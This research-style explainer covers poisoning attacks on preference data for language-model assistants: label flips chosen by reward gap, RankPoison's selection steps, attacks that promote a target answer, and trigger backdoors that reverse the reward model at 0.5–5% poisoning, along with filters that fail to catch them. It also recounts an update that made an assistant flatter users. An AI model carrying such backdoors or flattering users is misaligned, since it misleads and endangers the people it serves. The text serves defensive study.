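# Data poisoning of the preference data used to tune language model assistants

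## How preference labels shape an assistant, and who can tamper with them

Data poisoning means deliberately inserting or altering training records so that a model trained on them behaves as an attacker wants. Most early research on poisoning language data dealt with classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are a different target because their makers tune them partly on human opinion. A person, called a labeller, reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better answer. The prompt, both answers and the label together form a preference pair. Labellers may be paid contractors or users who rate answers in a chat window.

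Developers collect preference labels because pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a large corpus, leaves it prone to reproduce whatever the corpus contained, including harmful material. Preference tuning moves the model towards answers that people find helpful and safe. The labels often can't be checked against a correct answer. For example, which of two condolence letters is kinder is a matter of judgement, and a labeller's lie about it is recorded in the same form as an honest but unusual opinion.

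### From one label to the finished assistant

OpenAI set out the standard procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to sample prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers to produce a starting model. Contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers to the same prompt. By ranking nine answers, one labeller could produce 36 preference pairs from a single prompt. The training loss averaged over the pairs in each ranking so that long rankings didn't outweigh short ones, but a labeller who reversed a ranking would still have flipped every pair in it.

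The next step trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that also serves to rate sports players from match results, connects scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B, given x) = exp r(x, A) / [exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here x is the prompt, r the score, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the gap between the two scores matters, and the gap equals the log odds that a labeller prefers A. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. With w for the preferred answer and l for the rejected one, it minimises

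reward model loss = − average of log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l))

The loss contains no term for truth or harm, so if someone swaps the preferred response (w) and the rejected response (l) in a record, training pushes their scores in the opposite direction.

Reinforcement learning then tunes the policy, which is the assistant itself. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training step makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so the policy π maximises

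average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where y is an answer, π₀ is the starting model, KL is a measure of the distance between the two models' answer probabilities, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, work from the exact solution to this problem:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one, so a reward gap of Δ between two answers multiplies the odds between them by exp(Δ/β). When β is small, a modest error in the reward model causes a large change in what the assistant writes.

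Best-of-N selection is a simpler way to train against a reward model. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) sampled 32 answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest score, tuned the model on the selected answers and repeated the cycle three times. This selection can make a rare trait much more common if it scores well. Suppose 2% of answers praise a certain company and a corrupted reward model always scores those answers highest. The chance that at least one of 32 samples contains the praise is 1 − 0.98³², or about 48%, so nearly half of the next round's training answers would contain it.

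DPO, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model. They rearranged the exact solution so that the policy's own probabilities express the reward, and then put that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, where Z(x) cancels:

DPO loss = − average of log σ(β log[π(w | x)/π₀(w | x)] − β log[π(l | x)/π₀(l | x)])

A false label therefore acts on the assistant directly. There is no reward model in between for a developer to inspect or retrain.

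Both routes need pairs, and users of a chat product more often leave a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for such ratings, which are cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons. Let r now stand for log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)], the degree to which tuning has raised the probability of an answer, and let z₀ be the KL distance between the current policy and the starting model, which serves as a reference point. Then

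KTO loss for a thumbs-up = λ₊ · [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]

KTO loss for a thumbs-down = λ₋ · [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))]

and training minimises the average over all ratings. The weights λ₊ and λ₋ equal 1 by default, but Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend adjusting them when one kind of rating is scarce. With one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-down, they would give each thumbs-up 10 to 15 times the weight. A false thumbs-up would get that weight too.

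### Ten false labels in a hundred

Suppose 100 labellers compare answers A and B, and 90 prefer A. The best-fitting reward gap is the log of the odds, ln(90/10) = ln 9, or about 2.2. An attacker who flips ten of the 90 labels changes the split to 80 to 20 and reduces the gap to ln 4, or about 1.4. Flipping 40 labels produces a tie, and flipping 41 puts B ahead, 51 to 49. An attacker who can only add new records needs 81 to put B ahead, because each one adds a vote for B without taking one from A.

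The fitted gap moves this far because each false label has more weight in training than each honest one. In the reward model loss, a record's weight in the gradient is the probability that the model currently gives to the opposite choice. At a gap of ln 9, a record that favours A has weight 0.1 and a record that favours B has weight 0.9. Training settles there because the 90 records for A and the 10 for B then have equal total weight (90 × 0.1 = 10 × 0.9). Rafailov and colleagues derive the same weighting for DPO, whose updates are largest on pairs that the policy ranks opposite to the label. In KTO, by contrast, a rating's weight approaches zero when r is very far from the reference point in either direction, so labels that strongly contradict the model tend to have little effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues count this as protection against mislabelled data, but acknowledge that it can also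 make the method ignore correct examples that are hard to learn.

Flipping labels can change the assistant's behaviour well before it changes which answer most labels favour. Suppose β = 0.5 and the starting model writes B twenty times as often as A. If 90 of 100 labels favour A, the reward gap of ln 9 multiplies the odds of A by 9², or 81, so the fully tuned policy prefers A by about four to one. After ten flips, 80 labels still favour A, but the factor is only 4², or 16, and B remains likelier. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove more generally that, under DPO, when labels conflict and the starting model favours the minority's choice strongly enough, the optimal policy keeps producing it.

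If only ten people make the comparison and nine prefer A, the fitted gap is again ln 9, but five flips now reverse it. Few real datasets have even ten people compare the same two answers. A reward model generalises from each comparison to similar ones, so the counts in this example are better read as the number of labels that bear on one kind of question. Common questions have many such labels, but questions about a rare medical condition or in a little-spoken language may have only a handful, so an attacker needs few false labels there. This matters for demographic groups that the data cover thinly.

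### Three sources of labels

Contractors, users and public datasets supply the labels, and a dishonest participant can tamper with each source in a different way. OpenAI says its human feedback comes from AI trainers, red teamers (people who attack a model to find its faults), employees and consenting users.

A contractor typically receives a prompt and a set of answers and controls only the judgement, though in the InstructGPT project contractors also wrote some of the prompts. But each contractor can supply many labels. If 40 people share the work evenly, each supplies 2.5% of the total.

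Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists preference data among the company's training material and states that chats may enter training when a user presses a thumbs or feedback button. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) disclosed that the company had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as one of several reward signals. The other signals dilute a false rating by an amount that depends on weights OpenAI has not published. Users don't write the answers that the model learns from, but they choose their own prompts and can word them to make a particular answer likely. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that this indirect control can be enough to plant false claims in a model.

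Public datasets give outsiders the most freedom to tamper, since the developers who use them did not assemble them. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), one of the two that Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned in their experiments, takes its questions and answers from Reddit and its labels from Reddit users' votes. It holds 349,000 training pairs on 39,000 prompts. Anthropic's summary and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) confirm the use of public datasets, but neither specifies whether any of them contain preference pairs. The evidence that outsiders could tamper with preference data this way is therefore stronger for developers who tune models on downloaded preference data than for the largest companies.

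| Attacker's position | Prompt | Answer text | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor who ranks answers | Seldom; the company usually assigns it | No; the model writes it | Yes |
| User who rates answers | Yes | Only through the wording of the prompt | Yes |
| Customer whose prompts go to contractors | Yes | Only through the wording of the prompt | No |
| Forum member whose posts and votes feed a dataset | Own questions | Own replies | A few votes among many |
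| Person who adds records to a public dataset | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The customer in the third row can attack only by influencing what honest labellers see. OpenAI used customers' prompts for InstructGPT and capped them at 200 per user account, which also limits how much one attacker can contribute. In *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a survey of the wider field, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish attacks that change only labels, attacks that change only inputs and leave the labels correct, and attacks that change both or fabricate whole records.

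Some developers replace human labellers with a language model that ranks the answers according to written principles. This stops labellers from submitting false rankings, but an attacker could still tamper with the prompts, the answers or the ranking model's own training data.

### Poison, noise and disagreement

Zhao and colleagues define poisoning as deliberate, which separates it from other bad data. A tired contractor who clicks the wrong button produces random label noise, meaning errors that do not depend on what any attacker wants. The two are hard to tell apart on one comparison because intent isn't visible in a single record. If each of the 100 labels in the earlier example had a 10% chance of flipping by accident, the expected count would be 82 to 18, close to the attacker's 80 to 20.

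An attacker can reverse many more comparisons than the same number of random errors would, because the attacker chooses where to put the errors. If a dataset has 1,000 comparisons with ten labels each, all split nine to one, flipping 1% of the labels introduces 100 errors. Placed at random, the errors average one for every ten comparisons and almost never reverse a majority. An attacker can put five in each of 20 comparisons and reverse all 20. Testing a training method with 1% random noise therefore gives a developer little evidence of how well it withstands 1% poison.

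Honest disagreement between labellers is the harder case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI's contractors, who had been screened and given detailed instructions, chose the same answer 72.6% of the time, which OpenAI considered high agreement. More than a quarter of judgements can therefore conflict without anybody lying. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that whether to treat this conflict as error depends on what the labels are for. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure described above.) If labellers stand in for the designers, a dissenting label is a mistake, and the designers may overrule it or drop the person who gave it. But if labellers represent the public, their dissent is part of what the developer set out to measure.

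Companies have differed on whether to screen labelers by agreement. By Coyne's account, OpenAI's selection process for InstructGPT counted against applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time, while Anthropic's early work did not filter workers by agreement and banned only a small number for very poor quality. Screening by agreement probably makes careless sabotage harder, but it also removes honest people with minority views. Without it, those people stay, but so can saboteurs whose labels resemble theirs.

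Honest labels can also do damage. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI judged that several changes had together caused the problem, and that a new signal from user ratings had probably amplified it, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Although nobody had attacked the system, the episode is useful evidence on poisoning because it suggests that ordinary users' ratings can help move a widely used assistant in a direction its developer did not intend, and that the developer's pre-release tests can miss the change.

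### Poisoning rates and their denominators

Researchers usually report the size of an attack as a poisoning rate, the number of poisoned records as a share of all records in a dataset. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing which dataset it refers to. Baumgärtner and colleagues added 3,500 poisoned pairs to SHP, 1% of its preference pairs. They also used preferred answers to fine-tune the starting model, and 2,000 of the poisoned answers went into that smaller set, where they made up 5.1%. Reporting only the 1% rate would be correct but would omit the stage at which the poison was five times as concentrated. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an assistant, the poison made up 4.6% of the preference pairs but only 2.3% of the fine-tuning examples.

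Papers also measure the amount of poisoned data differently. Hillel and colleagues define a "poisoning ratio" as poisoned records relative to ordinary ones. Taken literally, this definition gives a ratio of 10% for ten poisoned records beside 100 ordinary ones, while the poisoning rate, the poisoned share of all records, is 9.1%. The difference is small at low rates and grows as the proportion of poisoned records rises.

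A narrowly targeted attack creates a larger discrepancy. In the imaginary dataset of 10,000 labels, the five flips that reverse one comparison give a poisoning rate of 0.05% overall, but 50% among the ten labels that bear on that comparison.

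## Flipping labels: what carries over from attacks on classifiers

An attacker who can flip only a few labels has to decide which ones. Researchers first studied that decision on the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. If f(x) is the classifier's output for an input x and the label y is +1 or −1, the loss on one training example is

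hinge loss = max(0, 1 − y · f(x))

An example deep inside its own class, with y · f(x) = 3, has zero hinge loss, and removing it would not move the boundary. Flipping its label raises the loss to 4, and training then moves the boundary to reduce it. An example on the boundary, where f(x) = 0, has a loss of 1 under either label. The most useful labels to flip can therefore belong to examples that had no influence on the boundary when correctly labeled.

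### Choosing flips for a classifier

In 2012, Han Xiao, Huang Xiao and Claudia Eckert framed the choice of which labels to flip as an optimisation problem. In the version given by Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022) in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, the attacker may flip at most L labels and wants the classifier trained on the altered labels to do as badly as possible on the original ones. Testing each set of flips requires training a new classifier, and there are about 17 trillion ways to pick ten labels out of 100. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

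The 2012 attack, called alfa, therefore uses an approximation. It treats each label as partly flipped, with a value between 0 and 1, and alternates between training a classifier with the current flips and choosing flips for the current classifier. At the end it flips the L labels with the largest values. The flipped labels tend to sharply contradict the classifier trained on the original labels, but a new classifier can still fit them.

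Xiao and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the training data and the algorithm, and who only wants to raise the error rate. One of their examples is a shared spam filter that learns from its users, where anyone with an account can mislabel their own mail. The thumbs-down button in a chat window gives an attacker a similar opportunity to mislabel responses.

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) let the attacker change an example's features as well as its label. Their method copies a training example, flips the copy's label, adds it to the data and then alters its features step by step, each time in the direction that most increases the error on held-out examples. They tested it on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the runs they show, adding one image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. An unaltered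 flipped copy did far less damage, so most of the harm came from altering the features, which a contractor who only ranks answers cannot do.

### A label that compares two answers

A classifier's label assigns one input to a class, whereas a preference label only ranks two answers. If a model scores answers by a weighted sum of their features, any feature value the two answers share cancels out when training compares their scores. If both answers are 200 words long, for example, flipping the label doesn't change how much the model rewards length. An attacker who wants longer answers has to find pairs of unequal length, and can use only the differences already in the dataset.

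The attacker's aims also change. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) study attackers who want to promote or demote a particular answer rather than raise the overall error rate. They add that a drop in test accuracy, a natural warning sign of a poisoned classifier, is a weak one here. People disagree about preferences so often that even a drop of more than 10% may not make anyone suspect the data.

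Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out exactly what one flip does to a simplified assistant, the log-linear policy. A fixed function ψ(x, y) describes each answer y to a prompt x by a list of numbers, its features, and training adjusts only a list of weights θ:

π(y | x) = exp(ψ(x, y) · θ) / [sum of exp(ψ(x, y′) · θ) over all answers y′]

The starting model π₀ has the same form, with weights θ₀. For a pair with preferred answer w and rejected answer l, let v = ψ(x, w) − ψ(x, l) be the difference between their features. The denominator is the same for both answers and cancels, so the quantity inside the DPO loss simplifies to

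m = β log[π(w | x)/π₀(w | x)] − β log[π(l | x)/π₀(l | x)] = βv · (θ − θ₀)

This m is the reward gap that the policy currently implies for the pair. The loss on the honest record is −log σ(m), and differentiating it with respect to θ gives

honest gradient = −σ(−m) · βv

A label flip swaps w and l, which reverses the sign of both v and m:

flipped gradient = +σ(m) · βv

Subtracting the first from the second gives the change that the flip causes:

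shift = [σ(m) + σ(−m)] · βv = βv

The last step uses the fact that σ(m) and σ(−m) always add up to 1, which removes the current weights θ from the result. These two factors are the record weights from the example of 100 labellers. The less weight an honest label has, the more weight its false replacement has, so the total effect of a flip is always the same. Since training steps go against the gradient, each flip moves θ a fixed distance in the direction of −v, towards the answer that people rejected.

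Suppose the first feature measures length and the second measures bluntness. If the preferred answer is longer and less blunt, with v = (0.6, −0.8), and β = 0.5, the shift should be (0.30, −0.40) at every stage of training.

| Implied reward gap m | Honest gradient | Gradient after the flip | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, at the start of training | (−0.15, 0.20) | (0.15, −0.20) | (0.30, −0.40) |
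| ln 9, when the policy fits the label well | (−0.03, 0.04) | (0.27, −0.36) | (0.30, −0.40) |

The same algebra applies to flipped labels in classifiers and in preference data. In a logistic classifier, flipping an example's label shifts the gradient by a fixed multiple of that example's feature vector. With preference data, the vector instead represents the difference between the two answers.

### From retraining to adding vectors

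Fixed shifts let an attacker add up the effect of many flips before any training takes place. Training ends where the total gradient is zero, and the loss that Yang and colleagues use, which includes a small penalty for moving away from θ₀, has only one such point. Let θ* be the weights the attacker wants, and g the gradient of the clean loss at θ*. Poisoned training then ends at θ* exactly when

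sum of βv over the flipped pairs = −g

Suppose −g is (0.6, −0.1) and the dataset has four pairs, with βv equal to (0.3, −0.4), (0.3, 0.3), (−0.2, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.2). Flipping the first two works because their vectors sum to −g, and none of the other 14 non-empty selections does. With 50 pairs there are about 10¹⁵ sets of flips, and finding the smallest one that works is again NP-hard. But the attacker can check each candidate set by adding its vectors, whereas an attacker on a support vector machine has to retrain the model each time.

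The vectors also put limits on the attack. Yang and colleagues scale the features so that no shift is longer than 2β, and reaching the target therefore takes at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips, where ‖g‖ is the length of g. A sharper condition takes account of direction. If B is the length of the longest shift and μ the greatest similarity between any two shifts, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for parallel, then no set of K flips can reach the target exactly when

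‖g‖² > B² · [K + μK(K − 1)]

A hundred flips can move the gradient by at most 10B when μ = 0 and at most 100B when μ = 1. An attacker therefore has a higher limit when the dataset is full of pairs that differ in the same way.

To test the theory, Yang and colleagues used a frozen language model to convert each SHP answer into 768 features. They took 50 pairs, selected seven at random to flip and calculated the target those flips would produce. They gave only this target to two search methods, and both recovered all seven flips. The faster method, which repeatedly picks the pair whose shift best matches the direction still needed to reach the target, took about 0.14 milliseconds. The researchers compared policies by summing the differences in answer probabilities. After retraining, the attacked policy differed from the clean one by 0.224, and in the SHP tests the policies trained on recovered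 flips came within about 0.012 of the target. On a set of 401 pairs with ten hidden flips, the faster method made more mistakes when many pairs were alike, but the resulting policies hardly changed because different flips had nearly the same effect.

These tests favored the attacker. Seven flips in 50 pairs is a poisoning rate of 14%, and the researchers derived each target from real flips, so a solution always existed. An attacker who starts with a goal may find that no set of flips achieves it.

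Real assistants also adjust their features during training. Flipping a label in a neural network still shifts the gradient by β times a difference, now between the gradients of log π(w | x) and log π(l | x), but that difference changes with the parameters, so adding up the shifts describes only what happens close to the target. For a reward model with fixed features, the shift is constant and equals v, though the assistant must still be trained from the reward model by reinforcement learning. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes a version of DPO meant to withstand label flips and tests it mainly on SHP.

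### Different goals call for different pairs

Experiments on full language models fit this picture, at least roughly. RankPoison, the attack that Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *RLHFPoison*, looks for pairs whose answers differ a lot in length and little in safety. The goal was to make an assistant's answers longer, which costs money when users pay by the token (a word or part of one), without making the assistant noticeably more harmful. The data came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset whose labels mark the less harmful of two answers. RankPoison selects its flips in three steps:

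1. Keep only the pairs in which labellers preferred the shorter answer, so that a flip rewards length.
2. Score both answers with a reward model trained on clean data, and keep the pairs with the smallest gaps, up to 25% of the dataset.
3. Flip the pairs with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of the dataset.

Wang and colleagues then trained a reward model on the poisoned data and used reinforcement learning to tune LLaMA-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For comparison, they flipped the same number of labels at random among the pairs that passed step 1. These random flips already favoured longer answers, which made them a harder baseline to beat.

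| Training data | Average length in tokens | Answers longer than the clean model's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.10 | – | 7.41% |
| 5% random flips | 73.51 | 57.09% | 13.65% |
| 5% RankPoison | 85.63 | 73.10% | 9.90% |
| 5% RankPoison without step 2 | 116.12 | 82.41% | 16.67% |

Step 2 gives up some length to preserve safety, which makes the attack harder to notice. The attacker doesn't need a clean reward model for this step, since an off-the-shelf harmfulness classifier worked about as well. However, RankPoison assumes access to the whole dataset, and its advantage over random flips disappeared when the poisoning rate fell to 1%. In a second experiment, flipping labels to favour exclamation marks put them in 76.31% of answers, compared with 1.70% for the clean model. A trait like this is easy to see in a single pair, so a contractor could favour it without access to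 anyone else's labels.

Wu and colleagues targeted one particular answer. Their simplest attack ranks pairs by how closely the rejected answer resembles the target and flips the labels of the closest pairs. On a 30,000-record version of PKU-SafeRLHF, flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, pushed the worst-scoring answer above the alternatives with 100% success. Flipping the same share was enough to demote the best-scoring answer.

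This is the lowest poisoning rate among these experiments, and the result depended heavily on the dataset. Wu and colleagues attribute it to the many near-identical answers in the data, which gave the attacker a cluster of pairs around the target to flip. The flipped pairs were therefore probably a large share of the pairs near the target, even though they were rare in the whole dataset. The language model experiment was run only once because of its cost. Wu and colleagues also tuned an assistant with the poisoned reward model, using a randomly chosen target and higher poisoning rates. The assistant gave the target answer 93% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1% and 99% at 5%, compared with less than 1% without the attack.

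The attack required more poison on other kinds of data. With Amazon product reviews, it reached 60–70% success at a poisoning rate of 1% and 100% at 5%. On two of three simulated robots, its success rate was only slightly above 50% even with 10% of the data poisoned. A low poisoning rate that works on one dataset therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate needed on another.

### Undoing what clean training learned

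A classic aim of attacks on classifiers is to make the model worse in general, and the equivalent for assistants is to make them harmful across all topics. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, tried this on three open models of about 7 billion parameters each, tuned with DPO on 42,537 pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. They trained a model on clean data and used it to compute each pair's DPO score, the implied reward gap m from the derivation above. Then they flipped the labels on the pairs with the highest scores and trained again.

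In the log-linear case, the score equals βv · (θ − θ₀), where θ now stands for the weights after clean training. This is the dot product of the shift caused by the flip and the change in the weights over clean training. Ranking by score therefore selects the flips that push the weights most directly back toward their starting point. RankPoison does nearly the opposite and selects pairs with small reward gaps, because its attacker wants to leave safety unchanged. Which labels in a dataset are most influential therefore depends on the attacker's goal.

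Choosing labels by score reduced the number of flips needed, but causing general harm still required many. Flipping 25% of the labels, chosen by score, damaged Mistral 7B about as much as flipping 50% at random. Random flips at 50% make each label equally likely to favor either response, which leaves no usable preferences in the dataset. The 25% attack still required flipping more than 10,000 labels, a rate Pathmanathan and colleagues call impractical.

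A backdoor needed much less. A backdoor is a trained-in behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, and here the attackers added a trigger to the end of each poisoned prompt as well as flipping its label. That takes control over prompts, which contractors seldom have. The results for Llama 2 7B after five passes through the data were:

| Poisoned pairs | GPT-4's harmfulness rating, 1 to 5 | Gap on a clean reward model |
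|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, random | 2.26 | 0.08 |
| 0.5%, highest DPO score | 3.42 | 2.46 |
| 4%, random | 3.43 | 3.02 |
| 5%, random | 2.93 | 4.26 |

The last column compares answers with and without the trigger, and a larger gap means a stronger backdoor. Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs, roughly 212 well-chosen records, was as effective as poisoning 4–5% at random according to GPT-4's ratings, but less effective than either according to the clean reward model. GPT-4 also rated the model with 5% random poison as less harmful than the one with 4%, which suggests that ratings based on 200 prompts are fairly noisy. Choosing the pairs well reduced the number needed on both measures, but the experiment was too imprecise to call the reduction eightfold or tenfold.

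More elaborate ways of selecting pairs did not improve on the DPO score. Ranking pairs by how far their gradients point along the average gradient beat only random choice, and spreading the poison evenly over different topics made no clear difference.

The DPO score also requires a trained copy of the model, so an outsider would have to use a substitute. Pathmanathan and colleagues compared the top 0.5% of pairs across their three models. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22% of them, and Llama 2 7B shared almost none with either. The SHP tests showed that two different sets of flips can have nearly the same effect, so overlap is only indirect evidence on whether an attack transfers. The direct test would be to poison one model with pairs chosen using another.

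The advantage may also be specific to DPO. Rando and Tramèr planted triggers in assistants tuned by reinforcement learning. Pathmanathan and colleagues report that this attack gained nothing from picking pairs with large reward gaps, and suspect that training in two stages, first a reward model and then the policy, weakens the effect of well-chosen flips.

Their experiments also showed that a smaller β made the models easier to poison. Each flip shifts the gradient less when β is small, so the bound of ‖g‖/(2β) flips would rise if g were fixed. But g is largely a sum of terms that also contain β, so for a given target policy much of this effect cancels. The remaining effect helps the attacker because, as explained earlier, a small β magnifies errors in the reward.

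### The same model for fewer flips

If only the sum of the shifts matters, then different sets of flips with the same sum produce the same model, and an attacker can look for the cheapest. One flip with a shift of (0.2, 0.4) can replace two flips of (0.1, 0.2) each. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, turned this into a method that takes the flips from any existing attack and searches for a cheaper set. Let t be the list of changes that the original attack makes to the labels and z the list of changes in the cheaper version. The method then solves

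minimise the sum of |z| over all pairs, subject to: the sum of z · v equals the sum of t · v

The constraint consists of n equations, one for each feature in v, while z has N unknowns, one for each pair. When N is much larger than n, many solutions exist and some need fewer flips, but when n is larger than N, the equations usually leave no choice of z. In tests on artificial data, solutions with fewer flips began to appear once there were about five times as many pairs as features.

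Kusaka and colleagues let the attacker change each label by a fraction and round the result afterwards, which makes the problem a linear programme that standard software can solve quickly. Alfa used the same relaxation but had to alternate between solving the programme and retraining the model, which is unnecessary here because the shifts are fixed. The theory also assumes that the features stay fixed, but in the experiments on language models the researchers trained the whole model with DPO.

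The method reduced the number of flips RankPoison made at a 5% poisoning rate by 8–13% on PKU-SafeRLHF (73,907 pairs in the version used) and by 20–30% on HH-RLHF (160,800 pairs). It gave no reduction on a dataset of 3,820 pairs, where features outnumbered training records.

The largest reduction in flips, about 30%, was for the small model Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, but answers were then only 27% longer than the clean model's, compared with 55% under the original attack. To judge this trade-off, we would need to know how the original attack performs with the same reduced number of flips. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the effect on length held up better, and for the largest model it even grew. The reductions are too small to change who could carry out the attack. For example, a contractor who supplies 2.5% of the labels can't carry out an attack that requires flipping 5% of the dataset, or even 3.5%.

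### Filters built for classifiers

Most defences borrowed from classifiers assume that poisoned records stand out. A loss filter trains a model, removes the records it fits worst and trains again. A spectral filter looks for records whose internal representations are extreme along the direction in which the data vary most. Wu and colleagues tried both against their attack on the language model, and neither had a significant effect. The loss filter failed even though they gave it an unrealistic advantage by using the true number of flipped labels and removing one and a half times that many records.

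Pathmanathan and colleagues tested filters on a Mistral 7B model trained with 5% poison. Removing the 10% of records with the highest loss missed most of the poison. Removing the 10% with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the pairs that the attacker had chosen by DPO score, probably because the model had learned these false labels so well that they looked like easy examples. The low-loss filter is still not a good defence, because it largely missed poison that the attacker had chosen at random or by gradient. A spectral filter and a search for unusual clusters of gradients also did poorly.

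To defend against RankPoison, Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of training records with the highest loss. The share of answers longer than the clean model's fell from 73.10% to 65.31%, but the share of harmful answers rose from 9.90% to 11.96%. The filter probably removed unpoisoned labels on difficult questions along with some of the poisoned ones.

A different kind of defence, ALIBI, adds random noise to the labels so that no single label has much influence, then corrects for the noise statistically. It worked better in Wu and colleagues' other tests. On the Amazon data, with 10% of labels flipped, it cut the promotion attack's success rate from 100% to about 60% and the demotion attack's to about 40%. On the language model, it had no useful effect even with only 0.3% of labels flipped. If the attacker's flips already formed a local majority around the target, adding noise equally to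 every label would not restore the original majority.

### Verdict on each technique

The following results for classifier techniques are limited because the experiments used language models with no more than 13 billion parameters, and most of the attackers could see the entire dataset.

| Technique | Verdict for preference data | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping chosen labels instead of random ones | Carries over | It beat random flips for longer answers, for general harm and for backdoors, though not at every poisoning rate |
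| Computing the best set of flips | Carries over to log-linear models, weakly to full language models | Following the gradient through retraining was too costly for LLaMA-7B; the least-cost method ran but saved at most about 30% |
| Making the model worse in general | Carries over weakly | Without a trigger it took about a quarter of all labels |
| Choosing flips with a substitute model | Carries over weakly | DPO scores pick different pairs in different models, but RankPoison worked with a substitute for its clean reward model |
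| Altering a record's content by following the gradient | Untested | The attackers changed labels, and in some cases prompts, but never the answers |
| Removing outliers or high-loss records | Carries over weakly | The filters missed most of the poison or made the assistant more harmful |
| Adding noise to labels (ALIBI) | Carries over weakly | It helped with product reviews and some control tasks, but not with the language model |
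| Searching for a clean subset by repeated training (Meta-Sift) | Untested on language models | Wu and colleagues considered it impractical at that scale |

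## Planted comparisons: what survives training, and how many it takes

An attacker who can only flip labels is limited to existing comparisons, but one who also controls the prompt or the answers can plant new ones containing, for example, a harmful request that ends in a trigger or an answer that praises a company. In the standard procedure, the reward model must learn the planted preference, and reinforcement learning must then pass it on to the policy. The two main experiments on this question had consistent results for the reward model but seemingly contradictory results for the policy.

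### A trigger that reverses the reward model

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies a labeller who wants to plant a universal backdoor, so that the assistant complies with any harmful request when the prompt contains a trigger and behaves safely otherwise. Earlier backdoors in language models had narrower effects, such as hostile text about one chosen name. The labeller writes harmful prompts, ends each with the trigger and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. The attack requires that labellers write their own prompts, as they did for HH-RLHF.

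To simulate the attack, Rando and Tramèr took random pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, added the trigger to the prompts and flipped the labels. They trained reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and measured their accuracy. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model gave a higher score to the answer people preferred.

| Poisoning rate | 7B, no trigger | 7B, with trigger | 13B, with trigger |
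|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% (212 pairs) | 74.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% (4,253 pairs) | 74.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

Poisoning 0.5% of the data cut accuracy when the trigger was present from about 75% to 44%, averaged over the two sizes. Accuracy without the trigger hardly changed, so a developer who runs the usual tests would see nothing wrong.

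The clean 7B model agrees with the human labels 73% of the time, so a perfect reversal of its judgements would give an accuracy of 27%. The drop to 44% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% is only a partial reversal, since the reward model favours the harmful answer in slightly more than half of comparisons when the trigger is present. At 5% the reversal is almost total, and the score gaps in favour of harmful answers are also larger.

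### Why reinforcement learning loses the backdoor

Rando and Tramèr then used the 7B reward models to tune policies of both sizes with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for assistants. They gave each policy 224 test prompts with and without the trigger. They scored the answers with a clean reward model, first removing the trigger from the prompts so that only the answers could affect the scores. In the standard set-up, the backdoor appeared at a poisoning rate of 5% and grew stronger at 10%, regardless of model size.

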